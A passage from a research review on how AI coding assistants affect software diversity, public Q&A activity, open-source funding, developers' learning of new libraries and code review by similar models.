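If Burtch is right, approaches could converge too once people stop specifying them. Without that direction, models do produce less variety than people. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems and estimated how many distinct solutions each set contained. The human sets averaged about 14 and the most varied model's sets about 5, even though the human sets were usually smaller. The models also tended to use whichever approach was more popular among people. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar narrowing in earlier models.

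The narrowing depends partly on how people prompt the models. When Jangra and Muresan repeatedly told one of the better models to write something different from its earlier answers, its answers became about 70% as varied as those written by people. Combining the ordinary answers of all 24 models increased variety less.

Developers with the same problem who leave the choice of algorithm to a model may get different ones by accident. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports 46,535 experiments that varied parts of the prompt unrelated to the task. These details could change a model's choice of algorithm completely, even when all the resulting programs passed the same tests. Naming the algorithm was the most reliable way to prevent this.

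When agents run a whole project alone, their work is not always more alike than people's. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex a question about immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times. Two of Codex's statistical models typically shared 70% of their choices, compared with about 45% for two human models or two of Claude Code's. Giving the agents the method reduced the variation between analyses for one agent but not the other.

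On Kaggle tasks, agents' solutions can differ more from the usual approaches than people's do. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran agents on ten past contests and scored how much each solution differed from the public human ones, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5 averaged 1.42, and human gold medalists who submitted after the contests ended averaged 0.74. But only 21% of GPT-5's runs would have won a medal of any kind. The scores don't compare agents' solutions with one another, so many runs could be unusual in the same way.

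### Contests and ordinary work

Kaggle contestants have a strong reason to choose their own approach, because the contests in Burtch's sample rank everyone publicly and a program that does what everyone else's assistant suggested is unlikely to win. A developer who needs a login page for a small shop gains nothing from an unusual one, and may prefer the most ordinary version because colleagues will understand it. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work like this.

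*Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) examined a programming course, where there were no prizes. It found that over 80% of students reused AI-written code with little or no change, and that their finished programs were very similar. However, the programs would have been fairly similar anyway, because the assignment came with a code skeleton and detailed requirements.

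Kaggle's practice contests, which have no prizes and which Burtch left out, could provide a better test. If competition keeps approaches varied, those in practice contests should have converged more since 2022 than those in other contests.

Naming styles do seem to be converging outside contests. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared the names of functions, parameters and variables in GitHub projects in six languages. The average difference in naming style between new Python projects fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Naming styles in recent projects in the other five languages had also become more alike, though at different times and speeds.

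Projects whose commits mentioned an AI tool followed each language's own naming custom more closely than other projects did. In Python, where people usually join words with underscores, 80% of function names in these projects used that style, compared with 73% in other projects. In Java, where people usually mark a new word with a capital letter, the figures were 86% and 78%. The same assistant can therefore make Python projects more like each other without making them more like Java projects. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference, because a mention of an AI tool is only a rough sign of who wrote the code.

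### Similarity inside long-lived projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026), a study of established software, seems at first to contradict these findings. It examined 25 Java and 25 Python projects as they stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 began before 2021, had several main contributors and later showed traces of coding agents. The researchers took all the functions present in 2021, those added by 2024 and those added by 2026, and compared each function with its 20 closest matches in the same project.

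Two language models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, scored how similar the functions were in meaning. A formula called CodeBLEU* scored how similar they were in wording and structure. The table gives the statistically significant changes in a typical project's similarity since 2021.

| Measure | Java, 2024 | Java, 2026 | Python, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, by CodeT5 | −0.055 | −0.052 | Not significant |
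| Meaning, by CodeBERT | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Wording and structure, by CodeBLEU* | −0.044 | −0.040 | Not significant |

On these figures, Java code became less repetitive and Python code did not clearly change. The fall in Java may be partly an effect of the method, because projects in the 2021 group averaged about 20,000 functions and those in the later groups about 2,000. A function is more likely to have a close match among 20,000 others than among 2,000, which makes the 2021 code look more repetitive. The 2024 and 2026 groups are closer in size, and similarity did not differ significantly between them in either language. With only 25 projects per language, the study could easily have missed a small change.

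Burtch found that wording converged in Python, while Marchezan and colleagues found no significant change there. Both can be right, because Burtch compared different people's solutions to one task and Marchezan and colleagues compared different functions within one project. Suppose an assistant writes the same function for retrying a failed download in a hundred projects. The projects become more alike, but none becomes more repetitive, because each contains the function only once. When an agent instead rewrites something a project already has, as agents often did in the tests of code reuse, that project can become more repetitive without becoming more like any other.

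Both studies found that code has not become more alike in every respect, and neither found clear convergence in what it does. Neither measured whether separate teams now solve the same everyday problem in the same way, which is where Burtch would expect approaches to converge. Neither had a comparison group working without AI over the same years, so other changes, such as new frameworks or more experienced contributors, could have hidden an effect of AI or been mistaken for one.

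Researchers could pick a task that many projects share, such as reading bank statements in a standard format, and compare the code that separate teams wrote for it in 2021 and 2026. To test whether assistants caused any convergence, they would have to give the same task to teams with and without an assistant. They should also record the prompts, because if Burtch's explanation is correct, the teams' programs would be most alike in the parts that their prompts didn't specify.

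## Stack Overflow, open-source projects and the supply of knowledge about new tools

The loop's fourth link requires developers to publish material that later models can learn from, and for years much of that material was questions and answers. Suppose a developer in 2015 tried a new library and got an error that its documentation did not mention. She posted the error on Stack Overflow and a stranger explained the cause. Anyone who got the same error later could find the explanation, and so could companies collecting text to train models. In 2026 she pastes the error into a coding agent, which reads the library's source code and fixes her program, but nobody else learns from the exchange.

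When a developer asks an AI assistant about an error instead of posting the question publicly, other developers can't find the answer. This matters little for an old library, because someone probably asked the same question years ago, but if the library came out last month, hers may be the first question about that error. So even if public questions fell by the same percentage for every technology, new tools would be worse off, because old ones keep the answers people wrote before 2022. The disadvantage would be smaller if people stopped asking publicly only about familiar tools.

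### The decline of Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provided early evidence that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions developers asked in public. The study compared Stack Overflow with its Russian version, a Chinese programming site and two mathematics sites. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and its free version was then poor at mathematics, so these sites should have lost fewer questions to it. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other four sites. The true effect was probably larger, because ChatGPT must have reduced posting on those sites somewhat too.

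In those six months, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, roughly the same drop as over the previous three years. Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received barely changed, so the site was losing good questions as well as poor ones.

Since then, the flow of questions has almost stopped. Malo and colleagues counted 986 new questions in September 2026, compared with an average of 112,934 a month in 2022 and a peak of about 207,000 in March 2014. The number had already fallen by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, so AI is not the only cause.

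In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents said they ask an AI when they need an answer, and 83% said they search online. For simple questions, 64% visit the site less, while 16% visit more to check the sources behind AI answers. The survey mostly reaches people who still follow Stack Overflow, so developers in general have probably moved away from it more than these figures suggest.

Questions on public forums did not decline everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that informational questions on Reddit fell by at most 3.4%, if at all. But its main estimates end before the summer of 2023, and they do not show that programmers moved their questions to Reddit.

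### Old and new technologies

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied over two million Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. By the end, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. All 30 languages declined, and those with more questions before ChatGPT tended to decline faster, although the earlier number of questions explained only 23% of the differences between languages.

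Topics within Python followed the same pattern. The most common fifth of topics lost share to the rarest fifth, and Han and colleagues found no such shift in the years just before ChatGPT. Easy questions also fell from 33% of Python questions to about 7%. People therefore seem to have first stopped asking the questions that models could already help with. Losing these questions also harms later models least, since the archive already contains many similar ones.

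Rare topics still lost questions. When the total falls by 80%, a topic needs five times its old share to keep the same number of questions. The paper also concludes that almost all the loss of easy questions was in common topics, but its estimates do not clearly support this. The weekly change in the trend for basic questions was −0.13 percentage points for common tags and −0.11 for rare ones. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the first and is based on far fewer questions.

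Rare topics and new topics are also different. Han and colleagues sorted topics into two groups by their popularity before ChatGPT, so a tool released in 2024 is in neither group, while Fortran counts as a language with little data even though it is about seventy years old.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring new tools. It found 6,503 tags (topic labels) that first appeared on Stack Overflow in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly answered questions before ChatGPT used one of these tags in 3.3% of their own questions, compared with 1.9% for people who had mainly asked questions. So some discussion of new subjects continued, and the most experienced members contributed to it. But the study doesn't report how many questions had new tags in a typical earlier year, so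 it cannot show whether new tools were getting less attention than before.

Ethereum, a platform launched in 2015 for programs that run on a blockchain, has its own question site on the same system as Stack Overflow. Activity there has fallen too, even though Ethereum is fairly new. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions fell by about 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the median wait for a first answer rose to almost 13 hours. AI cannot explain all of the site's problems. The most reputable members' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, and interest in cryptocurrency rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

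A direct test would compare tools at the same age. Researchers could take libraries released in 2015 and in 2024 that had similar numbers of users after two years, and count the public questions, answers and tutorials about each. They would have to include GitHub and chat groups as well as Stack Overflow, because users of newer projects may get their answers elsewhere.

### How attention pays for open-source projects

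Fewer people could also write and publish new tools. Many of the libraries that assistants use are open source, meaning that anyone can read, use and change their code for free. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of why people publish such code and what happens when users reach it through an AI agent. In vibe coding, a person describes the software they want and an agent builds it, often without the person knowing which libraries it uses.

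In the model, a developer first invests in building a project without knowing how good it will turn out to be. She then decides whether to publish it, which requires extra work on documentation and upkeep. Better projects attract more users, and each user brings her some reward. A user might buy a paid product after reading the documentation, hire her as a consultant, or add to a reputation that helps her get a job. She publishes if the total reward justifies the extra work.

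Suppose a library costs $10,000 a year to publish and each user is worth $1 to its developers, so it needs 10,000 users to break even. If 70% of users now work through an agent and never see the documentation, the average user is worth 30 cents, and the library needs 33,333 users. Developers of libraries with fewer users give up, and some of their users move to the remaining libraries, which keeps a few more of those above the threshold. The total reward has fallen by 70% while the cost of maintaining each library hasn't changed, so in the end that reward can support 70% fewer libraries.

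AI also makes software cheaper to build, which encourages people to start projects. In the paper's example, where 70% of use goes through AI, the saving is only about 12% because the model assumes that people still do most of the work of designing and overseeing a project. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for that example, using its preferred values.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users also reach libraries through AI |
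|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Libraries published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published libraries | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The first column covers a period when AI helps developers write code but everyone still reads documentation. More people start projects, but the total reward is the same, so that reward supports the same number of published libraries. In the second column, the loss of reward outweighs the benefit of easier development.

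At first, the developers who stop sharing are those with small audiences. Over time, the larger loss comes from people who never start a project. Koren and colleagues say in their introduction that a project will have to be better to be worth publishing, but in their final result the quality threshold falls slightly because there are far fewer competitors.

### The assumptions behind the result

The prediction depends mainly on the assumption that users who work through AI bring the developer no reward. In the same example, the average reward per user can fall by only 11% before fewer people start projects. To stay within that limit, each user who works through AI would have to bring the developer at least 84% as much reward as a direct user, or at least 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the library, such as grants and company contracts.

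The model also holds the total number of users constant, although AI may bring in many people who would never have used a library before. If the number of users tripled and 30% of them still used libraries directly, there would be 90% as many direct users as before, just enough to keep people starting as many projects as they did without AI.

The model also assumes that the cost of publishing is fixed, but in practice an agent can reduce it by writing documentation, answering bug reports and preparing releases. If these savings matched the fall in reward, the number of published libraries would not change. AI can also add to maintainers' work. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, who said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text.

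Finally, the model leaves out people who publish a tool because they need it themselves or because an employer pays them to. A company that publishes its internal testing tool, for example, does not depend on outsiders reading the documentation. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time.

The model does not distinguish between old and new libraries, so it predicts less open-source software overall, not a shift toward old tools. But the developer of an established library has already built it and only needs enough reward to justify maintaining it, while someone starting a new one needs enough to justify both building and maintaining it. If rewards fall, the decline will probably be greater among new libraries.

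Under one remedy in the paper, AI companies would share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use their libraries, similar to how Spotify pays musicians. This is technically feasible because agents already record which packages they load. However, most of the money would go to the libraries that agents pick by default. This would help keep those libraries maintained but do little for new rivals that agents do not yet use.

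### Tailwind

Tailwind CSS shows that a tool can gain users through AI while its maker loses income. Claude and ChatGPT used this free styling tool every time in the small Vale.Rocks test. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earns money by selling products such as ready-made page components.

In January 2026, Tailwind's chief executive, Adam Wathan, announced that the company had laid off 75% of its engineering team the day before because of AI's "brutal impact" on the business. That was three of four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, Wathan said that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. People found the paid products only through the documentation.

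These figures fit the model's main assumption, since the company earned less as use grew. But fewer visits explain only part of the loss. Visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, so each remaining visit brought in only a third as much as before. One likely reason is that an agent can write the page components that Tailwind sells, just as agents replace small libraries with custom code. Charging each customer only once may also have contributed, because a company that does this has to keep finding new customers, so a drop in visits hurts it sooner. Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, an interview with Wathan, covers whether Tailwind should have used recurring payments.

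Tailwind was not yet losing money when it made the layoffs. In Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan describes a decline so slow that he kept believing it had stopped. He then made a proper forecast, which showed that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months. These figures all come from the company, and only the company can see how its customers found it.

PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable and two other companies publicly committed on January 8, soon after the layoffs, to sponsoring Tailwind. Sponsorship does not depend on who reads the documentation, so it is the kind of income that Koren and colleagues' model requires. Vercel's chief executive called Tailwind "foundational web infrastructure", a description that would fit few new frameworks. If sponsors pay mainly for tools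 that they and their customers already depend on, sponsorship will help popular tools survive but leave new ones without an equivalent source of income.

Koren and colleagues also show that Tailwind's downloads rose while Stack Overflow questions about it fell. This is weaker evidence than Wathan's figures, because questions about almost everything fell over the same period.

### More packages, but perhaps not more users

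People are publishing many more libraries, which suggests that open source is not yet shrinking as the model predicts. Malo and colleagues estimated how the trends in new packages and downloads changed on several registries in February 2025, when coding agents arrived. They tried to leave out abandoned packages, for example by counting a new Python package only if its author released a second version within 90 days.

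The table uses their estimates to show how far above the previous trend the monthly number would be after one year, excluding any sudden jump in February 2025.

| Registry | New packages | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | +20% | +29% |
| crates.io (Rust) | +231% | Not estimated |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | +134% | Not estimated |
| Packagist (PHP) | +73% | +13%, not significant |
| npm (JavaScript) | Not estimated | +82% |

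The timing only loosely matches the arrival of coding agents. Malo and colleagues tested each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the break point, and the best fit was August 2024 for Python, May 2025 for Ruby, and August 2025 for Rust and PHP. The dates for Python, Rust and PHP are at the ends of the range tested, so the true turning points may lie outside it.

These numbers are compatible with the decline that Koren and colleagues predict, because they expect it only after users' habits and developers' rewards have had time to change. But they also predicted no short-run change in the number of published libraries, as the table's first column shows. The most natural explanation for the mismatch is that AI has made publishing much easier, which their model does not allow for.

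A larger number of new packages does not necessarily give developers more choice in practice. Even before agents, most published code had little audience. Only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star, according to Koren and colleagues. Of 840,000 JavaScript projects published on npm, fewer than half ever became a dependency of another project. A second release within 90 days shows that the author, or the author's agent, is still working on a package, but not that anyone else has installed it.

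A registry's total downloads do not show whether developers are adopting new libraries. Suppose agents start a million new JavaScript projects and install React in each one. Downloads rise by a million even if nobody tries a library released that year. At the same time, ten thousand people could each publish a package that only they use. New packages and downloads would both increase, while use became more concentrated.

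Evidence from finished applications supports the same conclusion. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Mert Demirer and others that found more new apps in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. Malo and colleagues also compared a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products. The open-source projects started before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, while newer ones had a median of 4. The older projects have had longer to attract contributors, but the four contributors to a typical newer project could easily lose interest.

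Researchers could settle the question by following everyone who published a package in a given month and counting how many unrelated projects depended on it a year later. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) already measures something similar by counting the times programmers import a library new to them and the times they import one new to the world. Repeating those counts for projects that agents work on would show whether agents help new libraries gain users or mostly install old ones.

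### Where later models could get their training data

Public answers are only one source of knowledge about a new tool. An agent can also read the tool's documentation while it works, and AI companies have at least three other ways to train a model on the tool. These methods differ in how much they help a new tool and in who can use them.

#### Code that agents publish

Agents add large amounts of code to public projects, and anyone can collect it, including small AI companies and the makers of new tools. Heavy use of agents is much more common in newer projects, according to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*. One extreme example is the Craft suite, a set of twelve open-source applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Malo and colleagues found that it grew to 2.6 million lines of Rust in twelve days of public work, and that AI tools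 were credited in at least 61% of its commits.

This supply mostly covers technologies that models already know. The Craft suite gives later models a great deal of Rust to learn from, but nothing about languages its developers didn't choose. Its developers rate the typical application as only 50% ready for real work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that training a model on model-written text is like photocopying a photocopy. The comparison fits code less well, because a company can run code and keep only what passes its tests. But a program can pass those tests while using a new library in ways its designers didn't intend.

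Coding agents have also led people to publish files of instructions for them. Malo and colleagues found about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md. A project can use such a file to record the mistakes agents keep making with a new library, which is close to what a good Stack Overflow answer used to provide.

#### Data that companies buy or generate

AI companies also pay for human answers. OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Stack Overflow now advertises a paid data licensing service. A license lets a company use existing answers but does not produce new ones. The archive held 60.4 million questions and answers in January 2026. At September's rate, even if every question received two answers, the site would add about 35,000 posts a year, or 0.06% of the archive. Most of what a buyer gets is therefore about tools from before 2023.

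Generated exercises, like those in Kadam's method, suit new tools better because they need no examples from users. But the large AI companies decide which libraries are worth the computing power, and the volunteers who maintain a library usually have to wait for one of those companies to choose it.

#### Private usage records

Logs of users' sessions with an assistant are the closest substitute for Stack Overflow. When an agent has trouble with a new library, the log can contain the error, every attempted fix and the one that passed the tests, which is more detail than most people put in a public question. These logs also cover new tools from the first day anyone uses them, at least where users and their employers let the assistant's developer train on this data.

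Only the company that runs an assistant has its users' conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this favors whichever company gained users first, since its models can learn from those conversations while the public data its competitors need becomes scarcer. If a hundred early users of a new tool all use the same assistant, their conversations might improve that assistant's next model but no other. Someone who uses a rival's model would still get poor help with the tool and so have a reason to avoid the tool.

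The tool's maintainers cannot see these records either. In 2015, a maintainer could read Stack Overflow, notice that twenty people had misunderstood the same setting, and rename it or explain it better. In 2026, agents may work around a confusing setting thousands of times without anyone reporting a problem. An AI company could replace some of the feedback that public questions provided by giving maintainers anonymous counts of the errors its agents encounter with each library.

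## Learning a new library with AI, and who can check the code

When an agent works around a confusing setting, its user doesn't learn what the setting does. Suppose the developer of the chat server chooses Rust after all and has an agent write the whole program. The agent writes a function that holds up other people's messages while it waits for a slow database query. Nobody notices during testing with three people, but the chat freezes once it has three thousand users. A programmer who knew this part of Rust might have spotted the mistake, but the developer has never learned the language.

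In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) call what they measured a "production frontier, not a skill frontier". They do not claim that anyone learned to write the new languages unaided.

Developers can therefore ship code in technologies they never learned, even if there are as many experts as before. A separate worry is that less popular technologies will lose their experts because newcomers learn whatever assistants handle well. Suppose 1,000 people can review Erlang code and they review 2,000 changes a month, or two each. If agents help newcomers raise the total to 8,000, each reviewer has eight to read, even though the number of reviewers hasn't changed. If the total stays at 2,000 but half of the reviewers retire and aren't replaced, each has four.

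### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new library less well when an assistant helps them use it, and found that they did. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship program. Anthropic sells an assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and 29 had at least seven years' experience. All of them used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. The chat server failed to do this.

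Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Without AI, they then took a 14-question quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The quiz left out writing code because syntax is easy to correct with a web search or a question to an AI.

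The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17% and Anthropic's summary gives the second group's average as 67%. If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments.

The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished, so the averages probably understate the time saved. In a pilot study with 20 people, those with the assistant were significantly faster. Several of those without it had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Programmers often run into such problems in real work,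 so an assistant would probably save more time there than in this experiment.

Before using Trio, six people in the group without the assistant got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the group with it. Adjusting for how long people took on a warm-up exercise barely changed the result, but that exercise involved no asynchronous programming, so a small part of the gap may have already existed.

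The gap between the assistant's users and the other participants was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, and it rests on only some of the 14 questions, so it is less certain than the overall gap. But it fits what happened during the tasks, where the median participant without the assistant ran into three errors and the median participant with it ran into one. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, if a program calls an asynchronous function without the keyword "await", the function never runs, and Python prints a warning. Fixing this requires learning how Trio starts a task and waits for it, which was also on the quiz. The assistant's code usually worked the first time, so its users seldom saw the warning.

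### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups by what they asked for.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
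| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without an assistant, and took about as long. The other twelve averaged 33%. So half of the assistant's users seem to have lost nothing, while the other half lost far more than the average of 15 points.

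However, people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks how Trio handles errors may be more curious, or already know more, than someone who pastes in a finished answer. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant. The recordings suggest that retyping the assistant's code by hand doesn't help, since people who did so scored no better than people who pasted it.

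### What one session leaves open

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it could not measure what they might learn later. A developer who learns little about Trio while writing a program may learn it over the next month, when the program breaks and she has to fix it. The participants had no such reason to care about Trio. They received a flat fee of $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and would probably never need the library again.

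The experiment also used a chat assistant and a model that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because the user does even less of the work. They did not test this, but it is plausible, particularly for people who never read the agent's code.

Tom Smykowski, in a reply quoted by InfoQ (2026), pointed out that the experiment measured how people learn something new to them, rather than AI's effect on programmers in general. This is the important case for the loop, because a new tool is unfamiliar to everybody. But the effect on learning need not be worse for rare tools than for popular ones. If people learn a library by running into errors, then an assistant that often gets a rare library wrong may leave its users knowing more about it than a flawless assistant would. The errors would make it harder for the library to attract users, but those who stayed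 would be good at reviewing code that uses it.

Trials in other subjects suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends on whether people do the exercises themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review of such trials, describes one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor, which did the exercises for them, raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practiced responding to others with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures. InfoQ also cites a study of students which concluded that the kind of AI use it examined might not hinder performance and could help.

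*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds evidence from outside the laboratory. It found that newer groups of learners practice differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with working with AI. It can't show that AI caused the change. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for the causal link, so it does not independently confirm their result.

### Counting the people who can check each technology

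Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Quispe and Xu measured whether fewer people understand the less popular technologies. The experiment makes such a decline plausible, since people who have an agent write their Erlang may never learn to review it. But a person who ships her first Erlang program with an agent may also get interested and learn the language, which she would not have done without the agent.

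Job advertisements and course enrollments could easily mislead. Advertisements for an old language may rise because its experts are retiring, which looks like growing demand. Enrollments may fall for every language at once if people learn from assistants instead. The average age of a project's maintainers is more informative, because a rising age means that few young people are joining, but one busy newcomer can change the average in a small project. It would also be useful to measure how long a proposed change waits before someone with years of experience in the language reads it.

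A more expensive but direct test would be to sample people each year who had recently published code in each language, give them a short program with a planted fault, and measure what share found it without AI. If the share fell for Erlang but held steady for TypeScript, expertise would be becoming less common among Erlang users, even if their number was growing. If it fell equally for both, assistants would be reducing expertise without favoring popular languages.

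### When similar models write and review

A team that lacks a Rust expert can ask a second model to review the first one's code. This works well if the reviewer misses different faults from the writer. Suppose a model leaves 100 faults in a large program, and 40 of them come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing model shares. If the reviewer catches none of those 40 and 90% of the other 60, 46 faults remain, compared with 10 if it had caught 90% of all 100. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind would reduce the 46 only to about 41. Adding a person who catches half of all faults and doesn't share the misunderstanding would instead reduce them to 23.

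Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers per question, picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies, so using another company's model to review code may help less as models improve.

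These were multiple-choice questions, and code review is a different task. The paper also notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose the same wrong answer because it is nearly right. Such an answer could also fool a human reviewer. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the proportion that are shared rises.

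*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a more recent study in which models judged specifications that other models had written for Verus, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs. A specification states precisely what a program should do. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and the judging models missed a quarter of these failures. This figure alone doesn't show that the writing and judging models shared a blind spot, because no humans judged the same specifications.

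In the port of Bun, copies of Claude checked other copies' work and still missed bugs that users later found. Human reviewers might have missed them too. Kling had different models review Ladybird's port, which is cheap and probably better than asking the same model twice.

### One flawed default in many projects

Burtch distinguishes two kinds of monoculture. In technological monoculture, many organizations depend on one component, so they all fail when it does, as happened in recent disruptions at Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike. In algorithmic monoculture, many people rely on the same way of making decisions, so they make the same mistakes. An assistant can produce both, since it may install the same library in thousands of projects and make the same error each time it writes a feature itself.

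Using 42 as the random seed is harmless in a Kaggle contest, but suppose an assistant also used it to generate password-reset codes for websites. Every site with this flaw would produce the same codes in the same order, so anyone who knew the seed could calculate the next code and take over an account. The feature would still pass an ordinary test, because the code would arrive by email and work. If the assistant built 500,000 sites and did this on 2% of them, 10,000 sites would have the flaw, and an attacker who found it on one could try the others.

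A flaw in a shared library is easier to repair than one repeated in custom code, because the library's maintainers can publish a correction and developers can check their project's manifest to see whether it is affected. This helps only if they update to the corrected version, and agents choose versions with known flaws somewhat more often than people do. With custom code, the AI company can correct its next model, but the 10,000 existing sites stay as they are until someone checks them. Agents could help with this too, by searching public code for the mistake.

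Burtch argues that the usual audits miss this problem because they only check whether a suggestion is correct and secure for the person who receives it. They would also have to assess what happens when a very large number of people accept the same suggestion. An AI company is well placed to do this for common features such as logins and payments, since it can give its model the same request a thousand times and have security experts examine the few answers it repeats.

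### Does a checker need to know the language?

General skill may matter more for checking code than knowledge of any one language. The developer of the chat server could have simulated three thousand users without reading any Rust. She would have seen the chat freeze, and an agent could have looked for the cause. Bun's TypeScript tests checked its new Rust code in a similar way.

In the Trio experiment, the group without the assistant scored higher on the quiz at every level of programming experience, so years of practice did not make up for skipping learning Trio. But the quiz measured knowledge of Trio, and a senior developer who did badly on it might still have found a fault by testing the code. A fairer comparison would give people a faulty Trio program and any tools they wanted, and see who could fix it.

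Testing finds only faults that somebody thinks to look for. The developer would run the simulation if she knew that servers can freeze under load, as people who build servers generally do. But she would have no reason to test for a danger specific to Rust or Actix that she had never heard of. General skill can therefore replace much knowledge of a language, but it probably replaces the least in programs where a rare fault does the most damage.

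### More reviewers on fewer tools

Concentration could also improve checking, because the people who used to look after ten libraries could all look after one. Suppose ten libraries each serve a tenth of all websites, and each has a 2% chance of a severe flaw in any year. On average, 2% of websites are affected each year. If everyone moves to one library and its larger group of reviewers halves the risk, the average falls to 1%, but a flaw now affects every website at once instead of, usually, a tenth of them. The lower average is clearly better for hobby sites, but it may not be for hospitals or payments, where people can switch to a working system if only a tenth of the systems fail.

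Rust's standard library, the code that comes with the language, shows how popularity can attract reviewers. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a joint effort by Amazon engineers, academic tool makers and the Rust project to prove parts of the library correct. A language with a few thousand users could hardly assemble such a group. Even so, the contest's automatic tool has to skip more than 9,600 functions that work with many types of data, and nobody has solved the challenges on some of the code that lets threads share data.

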